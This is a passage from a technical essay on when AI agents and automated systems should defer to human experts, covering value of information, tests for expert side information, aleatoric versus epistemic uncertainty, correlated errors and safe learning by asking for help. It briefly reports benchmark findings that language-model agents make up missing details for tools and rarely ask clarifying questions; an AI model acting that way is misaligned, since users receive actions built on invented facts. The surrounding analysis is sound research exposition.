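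The value of showing someone a prediction can be negative because it is calculated from the loss people actually incur, not the loss from the best possible action. In one dataset, people sorted 1,000 emails into legitimate and fraudulent ones. They were right about 79% of the time unaided and 76% of the time when they saw a model's prediction. A system trained to estimate the value of each disclosure raised accuracy to about 81% when it could show the prediction for up to 30% of emails. A rule that showed the prediction where a classifier was least confident never did better than showing nothing. Giacchetta and colleagues explain that low confidence measures how hard a case is, not how much the information would help.

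On noisy photographs, help raised accuracy from about 77% to 85%. The confidence rule did better here, but it matched the trained system only when the budget allowed help on at least 80% of images.

Giacchetta and colleagues then ran two studies with 545 participants in total. On photographs, participants were right 80% of the time when the system chose when to help and 77% when they chose for themselves. On emails there was no significant difference. This may be because participants followed the model's advice on emails 96% of the time when they had requested it, but 85% of the time when the system had provided it unasked.

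An agent can also misuse what it reads, so a designer shouldn't assume that every message improves its answers. To estimate the effect of information, Giacchetta and colleagues compared decisions on the same cases from people who had it and people who didn't. This comparison is easier with a software agent, because a designer can run the same agent on each case twice, with and without the message.

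### Testing whether an expert has side information

All of this requires knowing whether the mentor has information the agent lacks. Comparing their accuracy, a natural test, can fail because a mentor who is often wrong may still know the fact the agent is missing, as the four-label example shows.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a test that avoids this problem. It requires past cases with three entries each: the recorded features, the expert's prediction and the outcome. If the expert uses nothing beyond the recorded features, then among cases with identical features the expert's predictions differ only by chance, and it shouldn't matter which prediction belongs to which case. The test checks this as follows:

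1. Find pairs of cases whose recorded features are identical, or as close as possible.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two predictions.
3. Compute the expert's total loss on the shuffled data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and count how often the shuffled predictions do as well as the real ones.

If swapping an expert's decisions between cases with identical records almost always leads to more errors, the expert was probably using information that the records lack. Suppose two patients have identical records, and a physician admits one and sends the other home. If only the admitted patient turns out to need hospital care, both decisions were right, and swapping them would make both wrong. The physician could get one such pair right by luck, but is unlikely to get a long run of them right that way.

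Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. Physicians had to decide whom to admit. Guidelines recommend the Glasgow-Blatchford risk score, which uses nine characteristics such as pulse, blood pressure and liver disease. A patient counted as needing admission if they required an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and returned within 30 days. About 42% of patients met this definition.

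| Who decides | Share admitted | Decisions that were right | Patients in need who were admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if the score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if the score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The score is far more accurate than the physicians. Much of this gap comes from the physicians' caution, since they admit almost everyone so that they miss almost nobody in need. But even when the score's threshold is cautious enough to catch nearly as many of those patients, the score is right more often than the physicians are.

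The physicians nevertheless passed the test easily. Alur and colleagues formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine characteristics. Swapping the physicians' decisions within each pair would have increased the number of errors in 42 pairs and reduced it in only 2. In the other 956, the number of errors would have stayed the same because the two decisions or the two outcomes were identical. If physicians had been guessing within pairs, a split this lopsided would occur less than once in ten billion tries.

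No algorithm that uses only those nine characteristics can reproduce this, because it must treat the two patients in a pair alike. A physician can ask whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score omits blood thinners, and the patient's records may omit them too.

One weakness is that the test assumes the expert's decision doesn't affect the outcome. Admission might lead to an urgent procedure the patient would not otherwise have had, and the physician's decision would then look well informed. Alur and colleagues point out that a separate specialist decides on these procedures, and that their study counted discharged patients who came back. This probably makes the problem small but doesn't rule it out.

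Passing the test also doesn't show that the information is worth acting on. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time on questions with two answers, a mentor is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the agent is right 63% of the time, so the mentor's answer never changes the decision. But suppose the agent's 80% is an average of easy cases, on which it is always right, and equally common hard ones, on which it is right 60% of the time. The mentor, still right 70% of the time, is then more accurate on the hard cases. Following the mentor on those cases raises the agent's overall accuracy to 85%, higher than either could achieve alone.

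### Cases that look the same to every model

An agent therefore needs to know where the mentor helps. Matching identical records is a poor way to find out. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) sorted 2,893 of the same emergency patients by the nine characteristics and got 669 groups, most with only a handful of patients. X-ray images would have no identical pairs.

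Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, loosen the requirement that records be identical. A designer first chooses a class of models that would be feasible to use, then divides the cases into groups within which every model's predictions have a covariance with the outcome of at most a small number α. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. The cases in a group may look quite different to a person, but no model in the class can usefully tell them apart. Finally, the designer checks whether the expert's predictions still covary with the outcome inside each group.

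If they do, a designer can improve on every model in the class. Let *Y* be the outcome, *Ŷ* the expert's prediction, both between 0 and 1, and *f* any of the models. The squared error of *f* within a group is at least Var(*Y*) − 2 Cov(*f*, *Y*), so no model can beat simply predicting the group's average by more than 2α. Fitting a straight line to the expert's predictions reduces the squared error of that average by Cov(*Y*, *Ŷ*)²/Var(*Ŷ*). A quantity between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most one quarter, so the improvement over every model in the class is at least

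$$4\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,\hat Y)^2-2\alpha$$

With a covariance of 0.1 and an α of 0.005, for example, the improvement is at least 0.03.

Alur and colleagues also prove a limit on the covariance for models that give yes-or-no predictions. If some model in the class accounted for everything the expert adds within each group, the covariance could be at most √(α/2). In the example this limit is 0.05, so a covariance of 0.1 shows that no model in the class accounts for everything the expert adds.

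They tried the method on 500 chest X-rays, using eight leading algorithms from a public competition as the class of models. The task was to detect atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. They took the majority vote of five radiologists as the truth and used three other radiologists as the experts. Overall, the experts and the algorithms did about equally well. But for 148 patients (29.6%), all eight algorithms reported a collapse. The experts' answers for these patients correlated with the truth, which the algorithms' answers could not do because they were all the same.

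This shows that the radiologists had something to add, but it is only weak evidence for deferring to them. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition and 42 did not. The algorithms therefore made 42 errors, all false alarms. The three radiologists made 41, 51 and 41 errors. The first radiologist avoided 18 of those false alarms but missed 17 real cases. A hospital that considers a missed case worse than a false alarm would get worse results by handing these patients over.

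Asking the first radiologist could still help. Of the 35 patients this radiologist cleared, 17 (49%) had the condition, compared with 89 of the 113 flagged (79%). The radiologist's answer is more useful if it can lead to a third action, such as ordering a second scan for the patients about whom the algorithms and the radiologist disagree.

In this experiment, the radiologists saw only the X-ray, so they had no side information in the strict sense, but for some patients they read the image better than the eight algorithms did. The method detects a mentor's advantage whether it comes from extra information or better interpretation, but does not distinguish between the two. A deferral rule does not need that distinction, because the source of the advantage does not affect the loss.

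The result was similar when people predicted from photographs which groups had succeeded at an escape-room puzzle. An algorithm was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the most accurate of four sets of people. Yet within every subset of photographs that a large class of simple decision trees could not tell apart, the people's predictions carried information about which groups had succeeded.

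For the emergency patients, Alur and colleagues used decision trees with at most three levels of questions as the class. This reduced the 669 groups to 7, which they tested on the remaining 724 patients. The physicians' decisions still carried information within groups, but adding them to the predictions lowered the mean squared error only from 0.1442 to 0.1362, which was not statistically significant.

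They then considered policies that admit everyone in a group, send everyone home, or defer to the physician. One policy deferred in a single group and automated 86% of decisions. It would have admitted 53.6% of the patients who didn't need to stay and 97.4% of those who did, while the physicians admitted 77.0% and 99.7%. The policy's figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers picked out the attractive policies using the same 724 patients. The policy would also fail clinical guidelines, which require an automated rule to identify at least 99% of patients who need to stay. Whether the physicians' extra knowledge justifies deferring in the other six groups depends on how much worse it is to send home a patient who needs to stay than to admit one who doesn't.

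### Looking it up or asking the user

Designers of language-model agents have a practical reason to distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, because each seems to call for a different remedy. In their survey of such agents, Lin and colleagues therefore match clarifying questions to aleatoric uncertainty and searches to epistemic uncertainty. Searching cannot settle what a user meant, and asking users for facts they may not know uses up limited interactions. A single uncertainty score lacks the information an agent needs to choose between asking and searching.

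Agents often fail to ask when they should. *AgentAbstain* (2026) summarizes earlier benchmarks in which language-model agents tended to make up missing details for a software tool instead of asking for them, and in which ten models asked for clarification too rarely, especially later in a conversation. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models often recognize an ambiguous question when told to analyze it, but rarely ask for clarification when told to answer it. Giving them retrieved documents made them ask even less, whether or not the question was ambiguous. These models seem to treat documents as a substitute for asking the user, even though a document seldom reveals what the user had in mind.

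The labels would correct that particular mistake, but they lead to others. Suppose an agent asks the user about whatever is aleatoric and looks up whatever is epistemic:

| What the agent doesn't know | Label | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| Which library the user means | Aleatoric | The user |
| Which hotel the user means by "my usual hotel" | Aleatoric | Past bookings |
| When the library closes | Epistemic | The library's website |
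| Whether the user is allergic to nuts | Epistemic | The user |
| Whether an unreliable tool returned the right figure | Aleatoric | A second call to the tool |

The rule works for the first and third rows. In the second, the agent interrupts the user unnecessarily, and in the fourth it searches for something that only the user knows. In the last, it asks the user to vouch for a tool's output. Lin and colleagues observe that noise in a tool's output is aleatoric when it arrives, but that the agent can often reduce it by repeating the query or checking another source. They therefore add three categories to the usual two, each defined by the source of the uncertainty: tools, errors that build up over a task, and other agents. Each has its own remedies, such as verification, going back to an earlier step, or giving less weight to another agent's claims.

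The entropy formula makes this problem worse because a deployed language model is usually a single model, which leaves no disagreement between models to measure. As Lin and colleagues note, the formula then classifies all the uncertainty as aleatoric, even when it comes from missing knowledge. An agent that relied on this result would ask the user whenever it was uncertain.

The value of information avoids these problems because it treats each source separately. Lin and colleagues describe such a method for choosing a clarifying question. The agent picks the question that should most reduce its uncertainty about what the user wants, and asks it only if the gain outweighs the disruption to the user. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) also requires the answer to improve the agent's later tool use. This is sensible because an answer can remove uncertainty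 without changing any decision.

The chatbot knows both libraries' closing times but not which library the user means, so it has a 50% chance of error. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1, asking the user is worth 0.5, and searching for timetables is worth nothing. If the chatbot can also look up the user's address, and 80% of users mean the nearer library, the lookup lowers the chance of error to 20% and is worth 0.3.

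If the lookup has a penalty of 0.02 and a question has a penalty of 0.1, asking is better, with a net benefit of 0.4 compared with 0.28 for the lookup. If the user is driving and a question has a penalty of 0.25, the lookup is better, because the net benefit of asking falls to 0.25. Doing both is not best in either case. The uncertainty and its label are the same in both cases, but the right source depends on how disruptive the question is.

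So an agent can decide when to defer by considering which source can answer and how burdensome it is to consult, without labeling the uncertainty aleatoric or epistemic. This also gives the right result in cases where the labels fail. It requires more of the agent, which needs some estimate of what each source knows. When the agent has no such estimate, it can guess the source from the type of question. A designer can make that guess an explicit rule that questions about intentions go to the user. This is clearer than a rule about aleatoric uncertainty, because other researchers would apply that term to different questions.

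## Errors shared across many decisions

The deferral rules described so far apply to one decision at a time. Some engineers think the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty matters most when many outcomes depend on the same belief. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen treat the labels as relative to a model, but they warn that epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on each other, and that an engineer who uses the wrong label may miss this dependence. For example, if she has overestimated the strength of a type of steel, every beam that contains it is weaker than she thinks.

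They illustrate this with two examples, one about systems of components and one about reliability over time. Both effects also appear in the example from the earlier sections, a structure whose load has a 2.7 in 1,000 chance of exceeding its resistance.

Suppose two such structures back each other up, so that a disaster happens only if both fail. If their strengths and loads are independent, the chance that both fail is about 1 in 140,000. Now suppose the steel for both came from the same unknown mill, and that strength varies between and within mills as it did in the second section. Each structure is as likely to fail as before, but the chance that both fail rises to about 1 in 13,500, roughly ten times higher. TU Delft's *System Reliability*, an online textbook, states the general rule that positive dependence makes it more likely that all the components in a redundant set will fail.

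Over time, a shared unknown can instead lower the risk. Suppose a structure faces a new, independent load each year, but its unknown resistance stays the same. An engineer who treats both as independent from year to year calculates a 12.5% chance of failure within 50 years. But if the resistance is high enough for the first few years, it is probably high enough for the rest, and taking this into account lowers the calculated chance to 2.0%. Both calculations give 0.27% for the first year.

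Nuclear safety analysts call this kind of dependence the state-of-knowledge correlation. As Choi (2017), in *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification*, explains, it arises because analysts estimate the failure rates of identical components from the same data. If the data understate the rate for one valve, they understate it for every valve of that type. Let *p* be the unknown probability that a valve fails, with an average of *p̄* over the analyst's models. The chance that two such valves both fail is the average of *p*², which is larger than the square of the average:

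$$\mathbb{E}[p^2]=\bar p^{\,2}+\mathrm{Var}(p)$$

An analyst who treats the valves as independent leaves out the last term and underestimates the average risk. Choi adds that analysts usually discard combinations of failures that seem too unlikely to matter, so this mistake can also lead them to discard the wrong ones. Guidance from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, covers how to check whether the correlation is significant.

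Accounting for shared data often makes little difference to estimates of nuclear plant risk. Choi cites an industry guideline in which a significant number of plant studies showed very small differences. One reason is that plants can suffer core damage in many different ways, and most of the risk does not come from components with shared data. Another is that data from the particular plant reduce the number of components whose estimates rely on the same records. Neither reason is likely to apply to many copies of one software agent.

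### A hundred servers

Whether errors are shared can matter a lot for deferral. Suppose the agent must decide whether to send the command that might destroy a company's records to 100 servers at once. As before, each server has a 1% chance of losing its records. In the random version, the losses are independent. In the bug version, there is a 10% chance that the software on all the servers has a bug, which would give each server a 10% chance of losing its records. In the wrong-disk version, there is a 1% chance that the command points at the wrong disk on every server.

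| | Random | Bug | Wrong disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of disasters | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| Chance of five or more | 0.3% | 9.8% | 1% |
| Chance that two given servers both lose their records | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

The last row matters if the company keeps its only backup on a second server. Each server looks equally safe in all three versions, but the backup is a hundred times less useful in the wrong-disk version than in the random one.

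The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty predicts this pattern exactly. If an outcome is 1 for a disaster and 0 otherwise, its variance is

$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\mathbb{E}\big[p(1-p)\big]+\mathrm{Var}(p)$$

The first term on the right is the aleatoric part and the second is the epistemic part. Var(*p*) is also the covariance between any two servers' outcomes, so their correlation equals the epistemic share of the variance. This share is 0% in the random version, 9% in the bug version and 100% in the wrong-disk version.

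*Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) uses the same fact to tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart. Suppose a network gives even odds that a picture shows a rabbit or a duck, and must then predict the labels of two identical copies of the picture. If the picture is ambiguous and each label is a separate coin toss, the labels match half the time. If the network hasn't learned to tell rabbits from ducks, it should predict that the labels always match. Its prediction for one picture is the same in both cases, so only a joint prediction for both pictures reveals the difference.

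Whether the agent needs the joint distribution depends on how the losses combine. For a course of action *a* with *N* outcomes, the expected loss is

$$L(a)=\sum_\theta w(\theta)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(a,y_1,\dots,y_N)\mid\theta\big]$$

If the total loss is the sum of a separate loss for each outcome, this expression is the sum of the individual expected losses. The correlation then has no effect, so the agent can apply the expected-loss rule to one server at a time. With a loss of 100 per disaster, running the command everywhere has an expected loss of 100 in all three versions. Deferring on every server has a loss of 200, so the agent should act.

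But several disasters together may be worse than their sum. For example, five or more might also bankrupt the company, an additional loss of 5,000. Alternatively, the first disaster might shut the service down at a loss of 400, and further disasters would add nothing.

| How losses combine | Random | Bug | Wrong disk | Defer on all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per disaster | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
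| 100 per disaster, plus 5,000 for five or more | 117 | 588 | 150 | 200 |
| 400 for the first disaster only | 254 | 40 | 4 | 200 |

When bankruptcy is a threat, the agent should defer in the bug version and act in the other two, even though the wrong-disk version has the most epistemic uncertainty. When only the first disaster counts, it should defer in the random version, which has no epistemic uncertainty, and act in the other two. So more epistemic uncertainty isn't consistently a reason to defer, even where the joint distribution matters.

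Correlated errors also affect agents that check each other's work. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time on questions with two answers, and a second copy gives the same answer. If their errors were independent, agreement would raise the chance of being right to 94%. If the copies always make the same mistakes, it stays at 80%. Suppose also that a wrong answer carries a loss of 1, and deferring to a mentor who is always right carries a loss of 0.1. An agent that wrongly assumes independence would act because it calculates an expected loss of 0.06, but its real expected loss is 0.2, so it should defer. A mentor that shares the agent's training may also make the same mistakes. According to TU Delft's textbook, a redundant system always survives if its components can never fail together, which suggests choosing a checker whose mistakes differ from the agent's.

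### Shared uncertainty and epistemic uncertainty

Two changes to the bug version show that whether uncertainty is epistemic is a separate question from whether errors are dependent across decisions. The unmodified examples seem to support the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, because their versions differ only in how much of the uncertainty is epistemic.

First, suppose each server runs different software, and each program has an independent 10% chance of a bug. The uncertainty about each server is as epistemic as before, but the disasters are now independent, so the chance of five or more falls from 9.8% to 0.3%, as in the random version.

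Suppose instead that there is no bug, but there is a 10% chance of a power surge while the command is running. A surge would give every server a 10% chance of losing its records. If the agent's model treats surges as pure chance, the uncertainty is entirely aleatoric, but the chance of five or more disasters is 9.8%.

So the agent needs to know whether its uncertainty is shared across decisions. Earthquake engineers are familiar with shared causes, since one earthquake shakes every part of a plant at once, whether or not analysts call its timing random. In a report on failures with a shared cause, the NRC says the fundamental question is the joint probability that two or more structures, systems or components fail.

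The label "epistemic" is still a useful warning that errors may be shared. An agent usually applies the same model to all its decisions, so if the model is wrong, many of those decisions will be wrong in the same way. Noise is more often separate for each decision. But this is only a tendency, and an agent that can calculate the joint distribution doesn't need the label.

Der Kiureghian's later textbook, *Structural and System Reliability*, combines both kinds of uncertainty in one "predictive estimate" for use in decisions. This is consistent with his earlier warning as long as the engineer combines them at the end of the calculation. In the bug version, averaging the probability across the models and then squaring it gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that two servers both fail. Squaring it within each model and then averaging gives the correct chance, 1 in 1,000. The agent therefore has to keep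 its models separate until it has worked out the result of the whole course of action under each.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* argues that epistemic uncertainty cannot be "priced in" to the loss minimization researchers use to evaluate many prediction methods. This is a fair criticism of methods that average the losses of separate cases. But a calculation over the whole course of action does account for the shared error, which is why the bug version's expected loss rises to 588. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* recommends starting with the decision of interest, which here concerns all 100 servers.

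### Estimates that will be revised

The National Research Council panel generally favored using the mean earthquake hazard but made one exception. It cited a 1995 study by Veneziano, who showed that decisions should depend only on the present mean if the mean will stay constant over a project's lifetime. If new evidence may change the mean, decisions should also depend on how large that change could be.

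The panel's example was a building that its owner must strengthen if the estimated hazard later exceeds a legal limit. Strengthening an existing building is expensive and a lower estimate brings only a modest gain, so a large upward revision hurts the owner much more than an equally large downward revision helps.

For example, the two earthquake models from the second section both give a 10% chance of a damaging earthquake in fifty years, but in the fault model this comes from a 20% chance that a fault exists and a 50% chance of a damaging earthquake if it does. Suppose the legal limit is 15%, and extra strength costs 3 during construction or 20 if added later. For simplicity, we count only these building costs.

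In the random-source model the estimate stays at 10%, so the owner should not pay for extra strength. Now suppose that in the fault model geologists plan to survey the site soon after construction. There is a 20% chance that they find a fault and the owner has to pay 20, an expected cost of 4, so paying 3 now is cheaper. If nobody plans a survey, the estimate probably won't change and the owner should again not pay the 3, even though the epistemic uncertainty is the same as with the survey.

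This agrees with the panel's own reading of Veneziano. The decision depends on how much of the total uncertainty future evidence might explain, rather than on how much of it is epistemic today. The owner can include this in the expected losses by treating a revised estimate as a possible outcome with its own loss.

The panel did not recommend calculating future revisions explicitly, even for critical facilities, because doing so would take even more sophisticated analysis than the method under review. Instead, it suggested showing how the mean hazard varies from one expert to another. Each expert's figure is a mean, so it doesn't depend on how that expert divides the uncertainty. The panel admitted that this approach was not entirely satisfactory, because it implies that future evidence may prove one of today's experts right.

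The same reasoning applies to actions that cannot be undone. Suppose an agent could delete an old dataset and save 2 in storage costs. There is a 10% chance that auditors will need the data, in which case having deleted it would cost 15. Deleting it now has an expected benefit of 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. If the auditors will announce next week whether they need it, and waiting costs 0.1, the agent can wait and delete the data only if they don't. Waiting has an expected benefit of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.7, so the agent should wait.

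If the auditors will give no notice, waiting has no benefit and the agent should delete the data now. Waiting is also unnecessary if the agent can restore deleted data for free and lose only the storage savings, because it can delete now and restore the data if the auditors ask. The expected benefit is then 1.8. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to wait when useful information is coming. Deferring has a similar benefit if the mentor has that information or will receive it before acting.

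### Deferring in the course of treatment

In medicine, deferring too late can do irreversible harm. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) studies a system that follows a fixed treatment policy and can hand any step to an expert. At each step, the system compares deferring now with following its policy for one more step, after which it may still defer.

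The system uses past records to estimate how patients respond to treatment, and draws several plausible models from that estimate. In each model, it calculates the long-term value of both options and subtracts a penalty for deferring. It defers if deferring now is better in more than a set share of the models.

Joshi and colleagues tested the method in an artificial environment, a diabetes simulator, and two studies based on the records of 32,960 people with HIV. They also tested one version that considered only immediate rewards and another that drew only one model and so ignored uncertainty about the model. Higher values are better, and the scales differ between rows.

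| Test | Full system | Immediate rewards only | One model only | Expert policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial environment | 8.0 | 5.6 | 8.0 | 5.5 |
| Diabetes simulator | 36.9 | 36.8 | 36.7 | 34.2 |
| HIV, first study | 14.8 | 9.7 | 9.3 | 14.1 |
| HIV, second study | 8.8 | 4.6 | 6.5 | 5.6 |

The full system deferred on 34% to 51% of steps. Looking ahead helped most in the artificial environment and the HIV studies, where a treatment's effects may take several steps to appear. In the artificial environment, the fixed policy tends to lead to a state with a large penalty. The full system deferred earlier, in states where the immediate rewards were still good. When deferring carried no penalty, the short-sighted version deferred only after reaching the bad state.

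Using several models made little difference in the first two tests but a large difference in both HIV studies. This is evidence for including epistemic uncertainty in the calculation, though not for separating it from aleatoric uncertainty.

The system separates the two kinds of uncertainty, but only to explain to the clinician who takes over why it deferred. It splits the variance of the long-term outcome into an epistemic part, which comes from disagreement between the models, and an aleatoric part. Joshi and colleagues suggest that if the epistemic part is large, the clinician might consult several experts or try an experimental treatment, and the designers might collect more data.

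Joshi and colleagues report two examples, one from the artificial environment and one from the diabetes simulator. In both, the epistemic part was only about 1% of the variance, so an agent that deferred only when the epistemic share was large would have kept control. The calculation held some of the models' parameters fixed, so it may understate the epistemic part. Joshi and colleagues call the rest of the variance irreducible, but add that careful treatment can reduce it. More data would not make the patient's condition less variable, but a clinician might by choosing a different treatment.

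The system's rule for deferring counts models instead of averaging over them. Like the percentile rules in the third section, it can therefore act in the random version of the single-server example and defer in the bug version, although the expected loss is the same in both. Averaging the difference in value over the same models would remove this dependence on whether the uncertainty is labeled aleatoric or epistemic, and would still let the system look ahead.

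Agents built on language models also make long chains of decisions, and Lin and colleagues show that accurate confidence at each step does not guarantee accurate confidence in the whole task. Suppose an agent states 90% confidence at each of ten steps and is right at each step 90% of the time. If its errors are independent, it completes the whole task correctly 35% of the time. If the only possible error is a misunderstanding at the start that makes every step wrong, it succeeds 90% of the time.

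Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that errors at different steps were related. They also found that averaging over all stages of a task could hide overconfidence that appeared only late. An agent that multiplies its confidence in each step may therefore misjudge the task's chance of success, and so misjudge the expected loss of continuing without the mentor.

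## Agents that learn from the mentor's answers

An agent that hands over a decision can see what the mentor does and use that information later. The expected-loss rule, applied to one decision at a time, leaves out this benefit. If the agent will face similar questions again, deferring can be worthwhile even when it raises the expected loss on the current decision.

In case C, a fixed rule determines the answer and only the mentor knows the rule. Suppose the same question comes up in 1,000 rounds, its answer never changes, and the agent can learn the answer only by deferring. Each deferral adds a loss of 0.6. An agent that considers only the current round acts, because its expected loss from acting is 0.5. It learns nothing from acting, so it does the same in every later round, for a total expected loss of 500. (If it repeats one guess throughout, it is right every time or wrong every time,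 and 500 is the average.) An agent that defers once and remembers the answer loses 0.6 in total.

The expected-loss rule gets this right if it covers all the remaining rounds. Let *b* be the agent's current beliefs, and let *V*<sub>*n*</sub>(*b*) be the lowest expected total loss it can achieve over *n* rounds. If acting teaches the agent nothing, then with *n* rounds left it should defer when

$$L_{\text{agent}}(b)+\Big[V_{n-1}(b)-\mathbb{E}_m\,V_{n-1}(b_m)\Big]>L_{\text{mentor}}(b)+c$$

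Here *m* is the mentor's answer and *b*<sub>*m*</sub> is what the agent believes after seeing it. The term in square brackets is the value of the answer for later rounds. At the start of case C it is 0.6, because an agent that knows the answer has no further losses, while one that doesn't can still lose 0.6 in the next round. The left side is then 1.1 and the right side 0.6, so the agent should defer.

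Over a long horizon, even an unreliable mentor can be worth trying. Suppose the agent believes that the mentor knows the answer with probability *r* and guesses otherwise. Deferring once and copying the answer from then on has an expected total loss of 500(1 − *r*) + 0.6, which is less than 500 if *r* is above 0.12%.

If all of the agent's uncertainty is aleatoric, no answer can change its beliefs and the bracketed term is zero. In case A, for example, the mentor's answer about one coin gives the agent no information about the next. Learning from the mentor therefore requires epistemic uncertainty, and this is the clearest place where the distinction matters.

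But the agent also needs to know how widely an answer applies. Suppose the 1,000 rounds contain 250 unrelated questions that come up four times each. The agent should defer the first time it meets each question, which loses it 150 in total. If the rounds instead contain 1,000 unrelated questions that come up once each, it should never defer, and it loses 500. In both versions the agent has 1 bit of uncertainty about each new question, all of it epistemic, just as it did when a single answer covered every round.

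An exact calculation has to cover every sequence of answers the mentor might give. With two possible answers to each question, 20 deferrals allow more than a million sequences. Researchers have therefore looked for simpler rules. Several make the agent defer when the models it finds plausible disagree, or when a situation is unfamiliar.

### Deferring on disagreement

The agent in Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, tries to act as its mentor would, in a world that never restarts. It has a countable list of models of the mentor, each giving a probability to every action the mentor might take next. After each deferral, the agent shifts weight toward the models that best predicted the mentor's action. It treats a model as plausible if the model's weight is at least α times the combined weight of all models ranked at least as high, including itself.

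For each action, the agent finds the lowest probability that any of these models gives it, and takes the action with that probability. The lowest probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the agent defers with whatever probability is left over:

$$\theta=1-\sum_a \min_{\pi}\,\pi(a)$$

Suppose two models predict whether the mentor will call heads or tails on a coin toss. If both give heads a 50% chance, the lowest probabilities are 0.5 for heads and 0.5 for tails. These add up to 1, so the agent never defers. If one model gives heads a 50% chance and the other gives it 90%, the lowest probabilities are 0.5 for heads and 0.1 for tails. These add up to 0.6, so the agent defers the remaining 40% of the time. If one model is certain of heads and the other of tails, both lowest probabilities are zero and the agent always defers.

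Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of θ³ over all future steps is at most

$$|\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right),$$

where |𝒜| is the number of actions and *w* is the weight the agent initially gave to the correct model of the mentor. A sum can only stay finite if its terms shrink, so the agent defers less and less often, although it may never stop entirely. The proof assumes that the correct model is on the list.

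They also ran a small simulation in which a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The agent chooses each restaurant's features at random, with probabilities that suit the client. The imitator started with about half a million models of the travel agent. Over 32,768 steps, it deferred about 487 times on average, which is roughly 4% of the clients' requests, and no client left. The theorem cannot explain this success, because with the α they used, its bound is above 10<sup>44</sup>, far more than the number of steps.

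*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a pessimistic agent that also receives rewards, scaled between 0 and 1. Besides its models of the mentor, it has a countable list of models of the world. It keeps the most probable world-models, adding them until their total weight exceeds a fraction β, such as 95%, and ignores the rest. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case value over the models it kept. A plan's value is its expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less.

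To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their weights, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It defers if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter suggest, as one option, a margin drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, so an apparent advantage of 0.5 leads to deferral a quarter of the time. This is close to the expected-loss rule, except that the agent judges itself by a worst case and the random margin replaces a penalty for deferring.

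If the true world and the mentor's true policy are both on the agent's lists, the probability of deferring goes to zero and the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, though there is no bound on how long this takes. The agent can also surpass its mentor. In one example, choosing heads gives a reward of 1, choosing tails gives ½, and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

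Both agents need a list of models that includes the true one. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses the distance between situations instead of models of the world. In its setting, every action has some chance of causing an irreparable catastrophe, and the agent never observes that chance. Small risks add up, so an agent with a 99.9% chance of surviving each round has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds.

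The agent uses the mentor's past answers to predict what the mentor would do now. It defers if the current input is too far from every earlier input where it deferred for this reason and the mentor chose the predicted action. It also defers at random on some rounds to keep improving its predictions. The approach relies on "local generalization", the assumption that an action the mentor chose for one input is nearly as safe for a similar input as the action the mentor would choose there.

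As the number of rounds grows, the share on which the agent defers goes to zero, and so does its extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor's. For this, the mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. (Formally, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension with inputs that are not too concentrated. Both dimensions measure how many different patterns of answers a class can fit.)

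Without such a limit, Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent whose share of deferrals goes to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides the inputs into many sections and makes the safe action in each unrelated to the others, as in the example of 1,000 unrelated questions but with much higher stakes.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends the result to agents that also collect rewards and whose actions affect what they face later. For *T* steps and inputs with *n* dimensions, the bound on the number of deferrals grows like

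$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

Ignoring constants, this is about 3% of a million steps if *n* is 1, but 53% if *n* is 10. So an agent that needs many numbers to describe its situation becomes self-sufficient very slowly. It must also judge perfectly how similar two situations are, which the paper compares to the unsolved problem of reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs.

None of these rules includes the loss from deferring. If 1,000 unrelated questions come up once each and each deferral adds a loss of 0.6, an agent that defers whenever its models disagree loses 600, compared with 500 for one that never defers. Accepting the extra loss may be sensible to avoid a catastrophe, but not to save a mentor's time on harmless questions.

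### Noise that every model agrees on

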